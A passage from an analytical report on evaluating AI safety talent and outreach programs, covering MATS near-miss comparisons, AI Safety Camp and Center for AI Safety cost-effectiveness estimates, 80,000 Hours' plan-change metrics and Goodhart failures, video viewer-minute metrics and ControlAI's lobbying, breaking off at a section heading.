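*Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024) evaluates an effective altruism conference in Australia that Fodor and Tidmarsh had helped organize. They surveyed attendees and a comparison group before the event and six months later, then subtracted the comparison group's change from the attendees' change. They found no effect, but the two groups differed noticeably from the start, and each had only 39 people. With groups that small, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be a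 large effect for one weekend. A member of the team behind these conferences replied that much of their value comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. An average over so few people would probably miss that. Thomas-Walters points out that the conference had an admissions process, which could have supplied a cutoff for comparing accepted applicants with near misses.

### What MATS could do with its own applicants

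MATS has unusually good records of its applicants, and they show how hard it can be to draw a line between accepted applicants and near misses. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 program, 804 reached the stage where mentors choose, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist.

A computed score decided most of who reached the MATS mentors, so the method could be applied at the score cutoff, but passing it probably raises someone's chance of attending by about 16 points at most, as in Chile. This is mainly because only 16% of those who reached the mentors got an offer, and partly because MATS also let people through by three other routes. Detecting a 15-point effect of the fellowship this way would take more than 25,000 applicants on each side of the cutoff.

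The waitlist is a much more promising comparison group. At least one mentor had ranked each of the 63 people on it, so they were credible candidates. Comparing them with the 126 people who got offers would reliably detect a difference of about 22 points or more, and combining three cohorts of the same size would lower that minimum to about 12.

Some of the 63 near misses may become fellows in a later cohort. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The evaluator should keep later fellows among the near misses and adjust for the smaller difference in attendance between the two groups, because counting them as fellows would remove the most persistent people from the near-miss group.

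### Objections to the comparison

An ML4Good staff member objected that the program exists mostly for its best three participants out of 15, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would reveal nothing about the program's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter safety work without the program, so it may make the most difference to people near the cutoff. The Chilean school gives this some support, since its estimated effect near the cutoff was larger than the simple difference between companies that did and didn't attend.

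But the reply doesn't answer the objection, which is about how much people's work is worth rather than how many of them enter the field. Suppose a star's work is worth 20 times that of a typical fellow. If the program raises the star's chance of entering the field by 5 points and the typical fellow's by 15, the program gains more than six times as much from the star. Thomas-Walters accepts that a near-miss comparison is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

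The same person noted that ML4Good's cutoff is not always arbitrary. It may admit 15 out of 100 applicants because only 15 meet its standard, and it would have admitted 25 if 25 had met it. This is less of a problem than it might seem, because the comparison depends on applicants just above and just below the standard being similar. The pitch score of 3.6 in Chile was also an informal quality standard, with no fixed number of places.

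Rejected applicants can also join other programs. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected the public profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, and found that 21.5% had attended more than one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges programs to direct rejected applicants to other opportunities. This helps the applicants but would narrow the gap between them and the fellows. As with MATS and Astra, the comparison would then estimate what one program adds while the others continue, not what the field would lose if they all closed.

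Clay's dataset is the largest of its kind and could supply the outcomes for a pooled study. Clay estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, but made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and no formal definition of safety work. The data cover only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, and they contain no rejected applicants. Clay called counterfactual impact the "Golden Egg" and asked for help measuring it.

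At MATS, mentors make the final choice, and they look for different things. One mentor might reject another's first choice, so a single ranking of all applicants would mean little. An evaluator can instead compare the last person to get an offer from each mentor with the first person on that mentor's waitlist.

Kidd worries mainly about time, because the most important results of a fellowship, such as new organizations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. That is a long wait if artificial general intelligence is only a few years off. Thomas-Walters answers that a study can use past cohorts, without changing how the next one works. Fellows who started in 2024 and the applicants who narrowly missed out have already had their 18 months.

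The follow-up date matters if a program mainly gets people into the field sooner. Suppose 60% of fellows and 40% of near misses have safety jobs after six months, but 70% of both groups have them after 18. A single check at 18 months would find no difference. Thomas-Walters suggested measuring the time to a first safety job instead. Even this can mislead when a fellow takes a job that a near miss would otherwise have gotten, because it improves the fellows' results and worsens the near misses'.

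### Should a program hold a lottery?

A commenter with a background in global health argued that MATS should go further and, for one round, assign places at random among its best applicants. Accepted and rejected applicants in that group would then differ only by chance, so the evaluator would not need to fit lines to the data and could use a much smaller sample. The commenter also distrusted studies of past cohorts, because a program could analyze its own data privately and publish only favorable results.

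Kidd thought a lottery would do more harm than good. Mentors are volunteers, and Kidd regards them as MATS's main clients, rather than the fellows. The best mentors want to work only with the best applicants, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. If they spent a few months with weaker fellows, the field would lose some of its scarcest research time. Kidd also doubted that the lottery's results would change much, beyond helping to compare fellowships with other uses of money and helping MATS staff choose what to work on.

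Others argued about fairness. One person called a lottery "ethically a bit savage" for applicants at a critical point in their careers. Another replied that when a program has twice as many good applicants as places, their ranking is mostly noise, so an announced lottery could be fairer than pretending to know who is best. Applicants who lost could get a certificate confirming that they had qualified. Life-changing opportunities have been randomized before. Researchers have reported early results from a randomized trial of Malengo, which supports Ugandan students at universities in Germany.

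Kidd's objection is strong against a lottery for every place, but weaker against a limited one in which mentors only take people they have approved. Each mentor could choose most fellows as usual, then name two acceptable candidates for the last place and have one picked at random. If this covered 40 places in each cohort, MATS would need four or five cohorts to reach 170 people in each group, then wait another 18 months for the outcomes. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years could reasonably consider that too late.

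A study of past cohorts would be faster and require nothing from mentors, so it is the better place to start. Programs can reduce the risk of selective publication by publicly registering their outcome measures and planned analysis before anyone looks at the data. One commenter also suggested that the person who decides whether each job counts as safety work should not know who attended the program.

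As of early December 2026, no AI safety talent program appears to have published a study comparing accepted applicants with near misses. MATS has not committed to including rejected applicants in its updated impact analysis. ML4Good's published assessment has no comparison group, but the program says it aims to add one for its next cohort.

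## AI Safety Camp and the Center for AI Safety: cost per researcher and per research year

A comparison group can show how many people a program has added to the field. To choose between programs, funders also need to know how much each added person cost and how much useful research they will do. In January 2024, the consultancy Arb Research estimated the cost per person added by AI Safety Camp. Six months earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had published models of how much useful research people added by a range of programs would do. Neither had a comparison group, so both relied on judgment about what would have happened without the programs.

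### What AI Safety Camp spends on each new researcher

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into teams, each with a research lead, to do a project and write it up. Its organizers commissioned the assessment and paid Arb $10,000 from money they had raised separately. One organizer said that the camp had too few staff to follow up with participants, and that the organizers mostly wanted to test their own beliefs about the camp. They also needed donations, and an appeal warning that the camp would probably end quoted Arb's preliminary cost estimate.

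Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10%. Because so few answered, they also looked up the careers of 101 people who attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps were all online, and enough time had passed for participants to publish afterward.

Holton and Yagudin counted someone as a possible new researcher if the person had published nothing before the camp and at least one thing about AI or AI safety after it, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Twenty-one of the 101 people qualified. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly turned toward safety after the camp. They estimated a conversion rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

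The survey gave a higher figure, with four of 24 respondents (17%) calling the camp pivotal. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the rate falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%.

Holton and Yagudin calculated a cost by assuming 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the range the organizers had proposed. The last row of this table applies the same arithmetic to the 1.6% figure.

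| Conversion rate | Cost per researcher, $60,000 budget | Cost per researcher, $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | about $37,000 | about $187,000 |

Their summary gives only the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000, as a range. This is slightly odd because the organizers know their own budget, so only the conversion rate is uncertain. A cheap camp would cost $6,000 to $12,000 per researcher and an expensive one $30,000 to $60,000, so $30,000 is the optimistic figure for the expensive camp. The conversion rate is also less certain than 5–10% suggests, since a standard 95% confidence interval for eight people out of 101 runs from about 4% to 15%.

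That interval accounts only for chance. The larger uncertainty is whether the eight would have become researchers without the camp. Holton and Yagudin warn that it draws people who are already interested in AI safety and might have broken into research anyway. Excluding experienced researchers doesn't solve this, because a keen beginner may also have been about to publish a first paper. If half of the eight would have published without the camp, every cost in the table doubles. On the other hand, the publication test misses anyone who went into safety work that doesn't produce papers.

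Comparing participants with applicants who were narrowly rejected might have settled the question, but the camp may not have had many such applicants. One alumnus recalled that the 2018 camp accepted about 80% of applicants.

The assessment was also not fully independent of the camp. Two of Arb's directors were alumni with friends in the camp's community, and the organizers could comment on a draft. The assessment names Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. He was also one of only four or five survey respondents who called the camp pivotal (the assessment gives both numbers). However, the main estimate doesn't depend on those answers, and Holton, who led the work, had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed.

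Another program's self-assessment produced a similar rate. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of the course's graduates, or 37%, were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when it began. BlueDot estimated that only 20 of them, about 6% of everyone who took the course, would not have been in the field without it. A simple placement count would credit the course with all 123, more than six times as many. BlueDot based its estimate on a 2024 survey and on career plans that participants had stated in 2022, so hindsight probably had less influence than in a survey alone. The program was still judging itself, though, and the similarity between the two rates could be a coincidence.

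### Is $30,000 a good price?

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid about $80,000 a year to support a researcher and $53,000 a year to support someone in training. They tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project. That conclusion depends on who pays the researcher afterward. If a university or company does, the donor gets the later research for free. If the same donor has to pay, the new researcher adds value only to the extent that their work is better than what the money would otherwise have funded.

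Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that a new researcher and a year of an established researcher's time are not really alternatives, because the field has to produce new researchers before it can have established ones. Kidd thought that mentorship, more than money, limited how many researchers the field could produce.

The camp's cost also covers only one step in a researcher's training. An alumnus described going from the camp to two rounds of MATS, then to about a year of grant-funded research, with more than eight months of funding left. If both programs count this person as a researcher they produced, each will report a cost per researcher that leaves out the other's spending. Kidd suggested judging each program by how well it does its own part of the process. A camp organizer rejected this, saying that participants arrive at every stage of their careers and don't move through programs in a fixed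 order. For example, one person who had led a project the year before returned as a participant in someone else's.

### The quality-adjusted research year

Counting researchers treats an outstanding scientist and a part-time assistant as equal. The Center for AI Safety tried to fix this with the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula, which in plain terms is

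QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The integral covers 60 years of a participant's career. "Role" combines the participant's chances of getting various research jobs with a weight for each job: 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. The program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it, and its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

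The Center's simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would work from year 2 to year 60. The program would lead them to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Leaving out discounting, each participant produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the program and none without it. Ten participants produce 11.6, and dividing by the cost of $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per million dollars. The program's whole effect in this example comes from changing what participants work on, although the full models also allow it to make them more likely to become researchers.

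The full models also include adjustments that lower the estimates, chiefly a time discount of 20% a year. The Center reasoned that research subfields often grow exponentially, so early work has more influence on their direction. With this discount, a year of research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one done today. For a program of undergraduate research stipends, the estimate started at 560 QARYs per million dollars, rose to 18,000 after adjustments for careers, ability and relevance, and fell to 340 after adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and the time discount.

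These are the final results for student and professional programs, with two hypothetical grants as baselines.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
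| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Baseline: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Baseline: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event comes out about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist, which is hard to believe. It cost around $15 per attendee and had roughly 350 attendees, and its estimated benefit was more than 0.4 QARYs for each of them. The Center assumed that attending would shift people's research very slightly toward relevant topics for the rest of their careers. Many attendees were professors, whose work is counted tenfold in the model, so a tiny shift adds up to a large benefit. But nobody could measure a shift that small, and if it was zero, nearly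 all of the benefit was zero too. The Center warned that socials can't be scaled up as easily as workshops and prizes, and it did not conclude that it should stop running workshops and prizes.

The student figures are also rough. The Center says most inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and that staff then adjusted them. Atlas's organizers were too busy to discuss their program's inputs, so the Center tried to err on the optimistic side, and Atlas still came last. The Center's own summer course did almost as badly, which is some evidence that the Center wasn't simply favoring its own programs, though it had already replaced that course with another.

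Relevance probably matters most. The Center rated work on trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model) as ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness, and rated some other research as irrelevant. It acknowledged that a program's estimated impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of relevance. A funder who disagrees with the Center about which research is useful should therefore substitute their own weights before using the table.

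### The missing multiplier

Readers wondered how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years. Someone familiar with the model replied that the hypothetical scientist was ten times as able as the average researcher and worked on trojans, which are ten times as relevant. That makes 100 QARYs, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student's total is only 8.7 QARYs, even over five years, because students have a lower weight and lower productivity.

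Another reader then looked for the tenfold ability in the published code. Every parameter file set the ability variables to one, and the average ability the code produced was also one. The reader asked where the 10 came from, but no one answered in the discussion of the student model.

The published figures may still be right. A result of 84 requires an extra factor of ten, which the code may apply under another name, or the Center may have used a different version of the code. The Center had also deliberately set ability to one in its models of professional programs. But the text on student programs gives averages between 0.9 and 1.5, and the reader should have been able to find those values.

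The discrepancy matters because the programs are judged against the baselines. If the scientist had average ability, the baseline would fall from 170 to 17 QARYs per million dollars. The student group would then look eight times as cost-effective as funding a scientist, instead of slightly less, and even the discontinued summer course would beat the baseline. Readers could notice the discrepancy only because the Center had published its code.

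### Putting the two estimates together

In the discussion under the AI Safety Camp assessment, a commenter asked how the camp would compare with the Center's programs. One of the assessors assumed that each new researcher would contribute ten QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher, that is

10 ÷ $30,000 = 0.000333 QARYs per dollar, or 333 per million dollars

This estimate is almost the same as the Center's 340 for undergraduate stipends. Another commenter called it much too optimistic because, at a 20% discount rate, even an infinitely long career is worth only five years of present research, and many of the camp's alumni would become engineers, who count for a tenth as much as scientists. The assessor then valued ten years of work at 4.5 years of present research, assumed that half of the recruits would become scientists, ignored the rest, and got about 75. A three-year delay before the recruits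 started work would halve that figure.

The comparison is just as sensitive to how many researchers needed the camp and how long they work. The table below shows the effect of changing these assumptions one after another.

| Assumptions | QARYs per $1 million | Nearest program in the Center's models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten QARYs per researcher, at $30,000 each | 333 | Undergraduate stipends (340) |
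| Only half of these researchers needed the camp | 167 | Funding a scientist (170) |
| They also work for three years instead of ten | 50 | Funding a PhD student (35) |
| Only half become scientists, and the 20% discount applies | 20 | Summer course (19) |

None of these assumptions is extreme, yet the camp drops from about the level of the best student program to the level of a program the Center had discontinued. Using $12,000 per researcher would multiply every figure by 2.5, and using $60,000 would halve every figure.

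A fair comparison would also assume shorter careers for participants in the other programs. If only the next three years of research matter, most student programs lose nearly all their value, because undergraduates who go on to a PhD will still be studying. The estimate for the funded scientist stays at 170, since all of that work happens in the first year. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore put more weight on direct funding than the 2023 ranking suggests.

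The conversion also treats the camp's recruits as average researchers on a topic of average relevance, whereas the baseline scientist's figure includes a hundredfold multiplier for ability and topic. If the recruits worked on trojans, all four figures in the table would be ten times higher. The gap between 333 and 170 is therefore a poor reason to prefer either the camp or the scientist.

### ML4Good's assessment

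ML4Good runs short AI safety bootcamps. The impact assessment it published in 2026 includes the response rate of its alumni survey and a full cost per outcome, both of which most of the audited programs had left out. ML4Good also tried to estimate outcomes for alumni who didn't answer, instead of assuming they had done as well as those who did, and put its caveats next to the main result.

ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps but before it sent out the survey, when staff may already have known how some alumni were doing. Its cost per outcome also counts graduates who would have entered the field anyway, and ML4Good can't correct for this until it has the comparison group it is planning.

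### Who should do the assessing?

Kidd doubted that an outside assessment is necessarily better than the usual kind, in which a large funder investigates its own grantees. In the discussion under *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the best AI safety grantmakers and evaluators. Judging a program's effect on existential risk requires detailed understanding of new research and AI strategy, and people with that knowledge are hard to hire.

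One critic saw this as the familiar excuse that a field is too unusual for the ordinary rules to apply. The critic added that choosing grants and measuring their effects are different jobs. GiveWell, for example, decides whether to fund the distribution of a diarrhea treatment but relies on specialists to measure the results. Another commenter pointed out that few people in AI safety have any training in impact analysis.

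Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be better than either an organization's staff or its funder. He said he would pay for a GiveWell for AI safety if doing so weren't an obvious conflict of interest, because the evaluator would be judging MATS.

Both sides seem partly right, because the estimates combine different kinds of judgment. Checking whether 101 people changed careers takes patience but can be done from public records, and Arb did it for $10,000. Arb didn't judge the quality of their research, which it considered too difficult, and Kidd's experts would be most useful for that task. An outside team could estimate how many people a program added, and funders could then apply their own views on relevance and ability.

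Coefficient Giving's detailed reviews of MATS would help with the second step, but they are unpublished. A funder can often see figures that a grantee would never release, but it also has some incentive to conclude that its past grants were wise. Outsiders can't check for that bias without seeing the analysis. One commenter wanted Coefficient Giving to publish even its rough calculations for grants above $10 million, so that other donors could use them and readers could find mistakes. Another worried that publication might corrupt the process, presumably because applicants would learn which numbers to aim for.

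A funder could limit that problem by removing confidential details from its reviews and publishing them only after making a grant. Coefficient Giving has so far said it is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards for how the career programs it funds track outcomes.

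## 80,000 Hours: what happens when an organization is judged by its own metric

The career adviser 80,000 Hours, which started in 2011, tries to move talented people into jobs that address what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It used to cover many causes, including global poverty, but since early 2025 it has focused on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. For several years it summed up its effect on people's careers in a single score and set annual targets for it. It later published an account of what went wrong.

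### Counting plan changes

80,000 Hours recorded a "significant plan change" when someone reported changing their career plans because of its advice and expected to do more good as a result. In 2015 it set a target of 50 a month by October 2016, and it recorded more than 200 that month. Because a raw count can grow through many small changes, 80,000 Hours had begun weighting the changes in October 2015 (80,000 Hours, 2016).

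Staff scored each change 0.1, 1 or 10, based on how likely the person was to have made it anyway and how much more good they would now do. Someone who pledged 10% of their income to charity because of 80,000 Hours typically scored 1. Half of the changes that scored 10 in 2015 and 2016 were moves into effective altruism organizations.

The scores required a lot of guesswork. For example, Michael Page left a law career for the Centre for Effective Altruism after reading an 80,000 Hours article. Page estimated the chance of still being in law without 80,000 Hours at 75% at that point and 50% five years later. Staff also had to allow for the hundreds of thousands of dollars a year that Page would have donated as a lawyer.

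In 2016 the total almost tripled, and the cost per point fell from £691 to £250. However, most of the growth came from small changes. Changes scoring 1 rose from 144 to 653, while changes scoring 10 rose only from 11 to 19, according to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017).

80,000 Hours then decided to concentrate on large changes, but it also set a target of tripling the total again, which was easier to reach through small changes. It dropped the target halfway through 2017. By then staff believed that some changes scoring 10 were worth about 100 times as much as those scoring 1. They stopped giving workshops, which they had recently considered hiring ten people to run, and switched to one-on-one advice. The number of changes scoring 10 rose to 50 that year.

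80,000 Hours also added scores of 100 and 1,000. In an appendix to its 2018 review, it recalculated its past totals using weights of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000, which it considered more accurate. With these weights, the total grew by only 15% in 2016 while spending grew by 13%, so cost-effectiveness barely improved that year. It had previously appeared to nearly triple.

The wider scale made the total depend on very few people. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded 1,986 changes scoring 1, 133 scoring 10, 20 scoring 100 and one scoring 1,000. The person behind the 1,000-point change accounted for about a sixth of all points. New points fell by 23% in 2018, but they would have grown by about 30% if 80,000 Hours had left this person out of the 2017 total.

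### What a follow-up found

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review to explain in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organization than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the impact of 80,000 Hours on the changes the review tracked was half what the review had claimed.

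80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, a public list of errors, describes overestimating its effect on people's careers as the most important mistake the organization found in 2019. Staff had been too ready to believe people who credited 80,000 Hours, especially people with other ties to effective altruism who might well have switched careers anyway. When staff claimed to have sped up someone's career, they had not properly counted the skills and contacts the person would have gained in the meantime. By the end of 2018, 21 career changes had scored at least 100. After staff adopted a stricter standard, five changes with scores that high no longer qualified.

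A twofold error might not have mattered much to donors. 80,000 Hours estimated that it spent about $45,000 and a little under half a year of staff time to produce 100 points, and the donors and researchers it asked typically valued a change of that size at $1 million to $3 million. It acknowledged that those valuations could also be too high. But errors in the scores can easily change an organization's own decisions. For example, a team might have to choose between a year of workshops that produce 400 small changes and a year of coaching that produces nine large ones.

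| Weights for small and large changes | Workshops | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10, as in 2016 | 400 | 90 |
| 1 and 100, as in 2018 | 400 | 900 |
| 1 and 100, correcting large changes for threefold inflation | 400 | 300 |
| 0.7 and 150, the updated weights | 280 | 1,350 |
| 0.7 and 150, correcting large changes for threefold inflation | 280 | 450 |

With the 2018 weights, the team chooses coaching. If it has overstated its role in the large changes threefold, those changes are worth only 300 points and it should have chosen workshops. Workshops win if the overstatement is more than a factor of 2.25, so Cotra's factor of two would leave coaching barely ahead. Inflating every score equally would not change this choice, but it would mislead a donor comparing the team with another charity. With the updated weights, coaching wins even after correcting for the overstatement.

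### What replaced the points

80,000 Hours spent about a year of staff time designing two replacements. For the most valuable changes, staff wrote detailed case studies and expressed the results in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", or DIPYs. Much like QARYs, DIPYs are weighted for impact and discounted for time, and they measure years of work at the peak of someone's career. The second, quicker system counted "criteria-based" changes. To count in the 2022 version, someone had to have taken a different job or graduate course, with at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

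In 2020, 80,000 Hours counted 188 criteria-based changes. It also added 12 top changes and removed an old one that no longer met its standard. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but only 266 met the criteria. The criteria required at least a 30% chance that the person would not have made the change without 80,000 Hours. Even if all 266 judged their own chances correctly, the expected number who would not have made the change otherwise could be as low as 80.

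The DIPY was too cumbersome to use as a main metric. The person who ran impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours until late 2022 said the figures arrived years late and took hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagreed with one another, and even with their own earlier ratings. Most of the case studies also relied on people answering questions from 80,000 Hours staff, and they might not have wanted to seem ungrateful to the staff.

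In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gave no total for either kind of change. Its main overall measure was the hours people spent with its content, which rose 30% from 2022 to 2024, while its spending rose 56%. In 2025, hours were already more than double the 2024 total, mostly because of videos. But its video team has estimated that an hour of watching is between 1/300 and 1/3 as valuable as an hour of reading the website, so the added hours could be worth a lot or very little.

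The review also reports that 142 people found jobs or other opportunities through the 80,000 Hours job board in 2024. In the first part of 2025, 80,000 Hours' recruitment searches led to 15 hires that it believes would probably not have happened otherwise, because the employers weren't considering these candidates and the candidates hadn't applied. That is good evidence that the searches found them, but the hires may still have displaced other candidates.

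### Four ways a metric can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that aiming at a proxy can break the proxy's link to the goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a score equals the true value plus a random error, because the highest scores will tend to have large positive errors. The changes that 80,000 Hours scored highest probably included many where it had overestimated its role, so a careful follow-up should lower their average even if the scores for all changes were right on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, using Bayes' rule. If true values and errors are normally distributed and half the variance in scores is noise, a change that scores 40 points above average should count as only 20 above.

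Errors with heavier tails are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values. That would be a serious problem for a total that depends on a few outliers, but 80,000 Hours has not published enough data to tell whether its errors have such a heavy tail.

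Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. A funder who chose programs by QARYs per dollar would pick the Center for AI Safety's conference social, whose score depends on a change in people's research too small to measure.

In causal Goodhart, someone's intervention breaks the connection between the metric and the goal. In 2018, 80,000 Hours removed several prominent survey requests from its website. The number of people who completed an impact survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and the number of changes scoring 1 fell from 632 to 487. 80,000 Hours thinks the drop in those changes was mainly because it was tracking small changes less carefully. It could presumably have raised the count just as easily by adding survey requests, without helping anyone.

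In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals respond to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a supposed reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. An AI safety funder that paid video makers by viewing time would give them a reason to pad their videos or buy views.

### Viewer minutes as a measure of AI safety videos

Manifund, which has funded videos about AI safety, used viewing time as the basis of its one published cost-effectiveness analysis. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, started with videos because viewing figures are easy to get and anyone can watch the product. They compared channels by the number of quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar, where

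quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The three weights stand for audience quality, message fidelity and message alignment. Alignment here means roughly whether the message is the one AI safety funders would want to spread.

Suppose a million people watch an average of 30% of a ten-minute video, for a total of 3 million minutes. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, that becomes 150,000 adjusted minutes. A 30-minute video with 50,000 viewers who watch half of it on average gets 750,000 minutes, but with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.8 it scores higher, at 480,000. Doubling each of the first video's weights would multiply its score by eight, to 1.2 million, and rank it above the second. Because the formula multiplies the weights, modest disagreements about each one can reverse a ranking.

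Abramovitch and Chen set the quality weights themselves. Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for years, ranked highly. Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights. When a critic questioned these results, Abramovitch replied that Rational Animations spends more than all the other channels combined, which lowers any figure per dollar. That explains the channel's average per dollar, but a donor would need to know what it could do with additional money.

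Abramovitch defended Miles's rating by saying that about 50 people, when asked about their favorite AI safety video makers, had all mentioned Miles first. This is decent evidence of Miles's reputation but weaker evidence of how much the videos affect a typical viewer, especially if the people asked already followed AI safety.

The critic also worried that the measure would reduce to the price of advertising, since anyone can buy views. Abramovitch answered that ads don't work very well unless a video also attracts viewers on its own. That limits the problem, but a channel with some natural audience could still buy more views.

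A commenter objected that the formula measures consumption and leaves out changes in what viewers do. One video maker similarly argued that short clips rarely get people to act, whereas many people in AI safety say Miles's long videos first drew them in. This seems right and is partly testable. Fellowships could ask all applicants which videos they watched before becoming interested in AI safety, and evaluators could compare the answers with each channel's viewing time.

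Mox already uses the figures to promote its fellowship for 20 video makers. *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* says that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 viewer minutes, but mentions no quality adjustment. An average across existing channels is also a poor guide to what new ones will achieve, because channels that failed to find an audience are less likely to be in the data.

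### Which remedies have worked?

80,000 Hours chose its measures in advance every year, with mixed results. In 2017 this left it with a target that conflicted with its strategy. In 2018 it missed its target of 2,200 points by 487, or 22%. With the updated weights, the target would have been 2,130 and the shortfall 62, or 3%. 80,000 Hours published both figures, but if it had published only the second, readers would have thought it had nearly met its target. An organization that changes its metric should report results under both the old and new metrics for at least a year.

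Using several measures has had the clearest benefit. From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships. Its newsletter subscribers doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and the marketing results generally met or exceeded its expectations. In 2025, an internal analysis suggested that the ads were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted. It decided to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, although subscriber numbers alone would have supported spending more.

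80,000 Hours has also rescored old changes. By the end of 2018 it had recorded 133 changes with a score of 10 and had downgraded nine that once had that score. Cotra's follow-up, which concentrated on top changes, led to a much larger correction. The two are not directly comparable, but having an outsider do the interviews probably helps.

Blind scoring is harder to arrange when scorers have to judge how much an adviser contributed than when they only classify jobs, and 80,000 Hours does not appear to have tried it. An evaluator could collect case studies from several organizations, remove the organizations' names and ask outside raters to score them all.

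Publishing failures takes little effort, and the public learned of Cotra's estimate from *Our mistakes*. But 80,000 Hours stopped maintaining the page in early 2023. In 2025 it considered not publishing a review, because it wasn't raising money, and then published a short one that it said was more positive than a longer one would have been. This fits Kidd's point that well-funded groups have little incentive to expose themselves to criticism. Funders could change that by requiring grantees to publish reviews that include their failures.

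## ControlAI: comparing a lobbying campaign with other campaigns

ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. In December 2024 it began writing to British lawmakers it had never met, asking for meetings. At each meeting, its staff explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, then ask the lawmaker to sign a public statement.

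The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. FutureSearch counted a signature like this as uptake, but for ControlAI it is an early step. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), describes a theory of change that starts with awareness among lawmakers and the public. Informed governments would then ban the development of superintelligence at home. Eventually a coalition of countries would agree to an international ban modeled on nuclear nonproliferation and enforce it with inspections and sanctions.

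By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 in the Westminster Parliament and 32 in the UK's devolved legislatures. It had held more than 160 meetings, and about three of its 9 to 15 staff worked on UK lawmakers. Of the lawmakers it met who weren't already supporters, about 48.5% then signed. ControlAI also credits its briefings with 20 public statements by lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to a government bill.

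The 48.5% partly reflects a selection effect, since lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. None of the signatures would exist without ControlAI, because it wrote the statement. It is much less clear how many of the 125 have done anything else about AI that they would not have done anyway.

### What happened to the amendment

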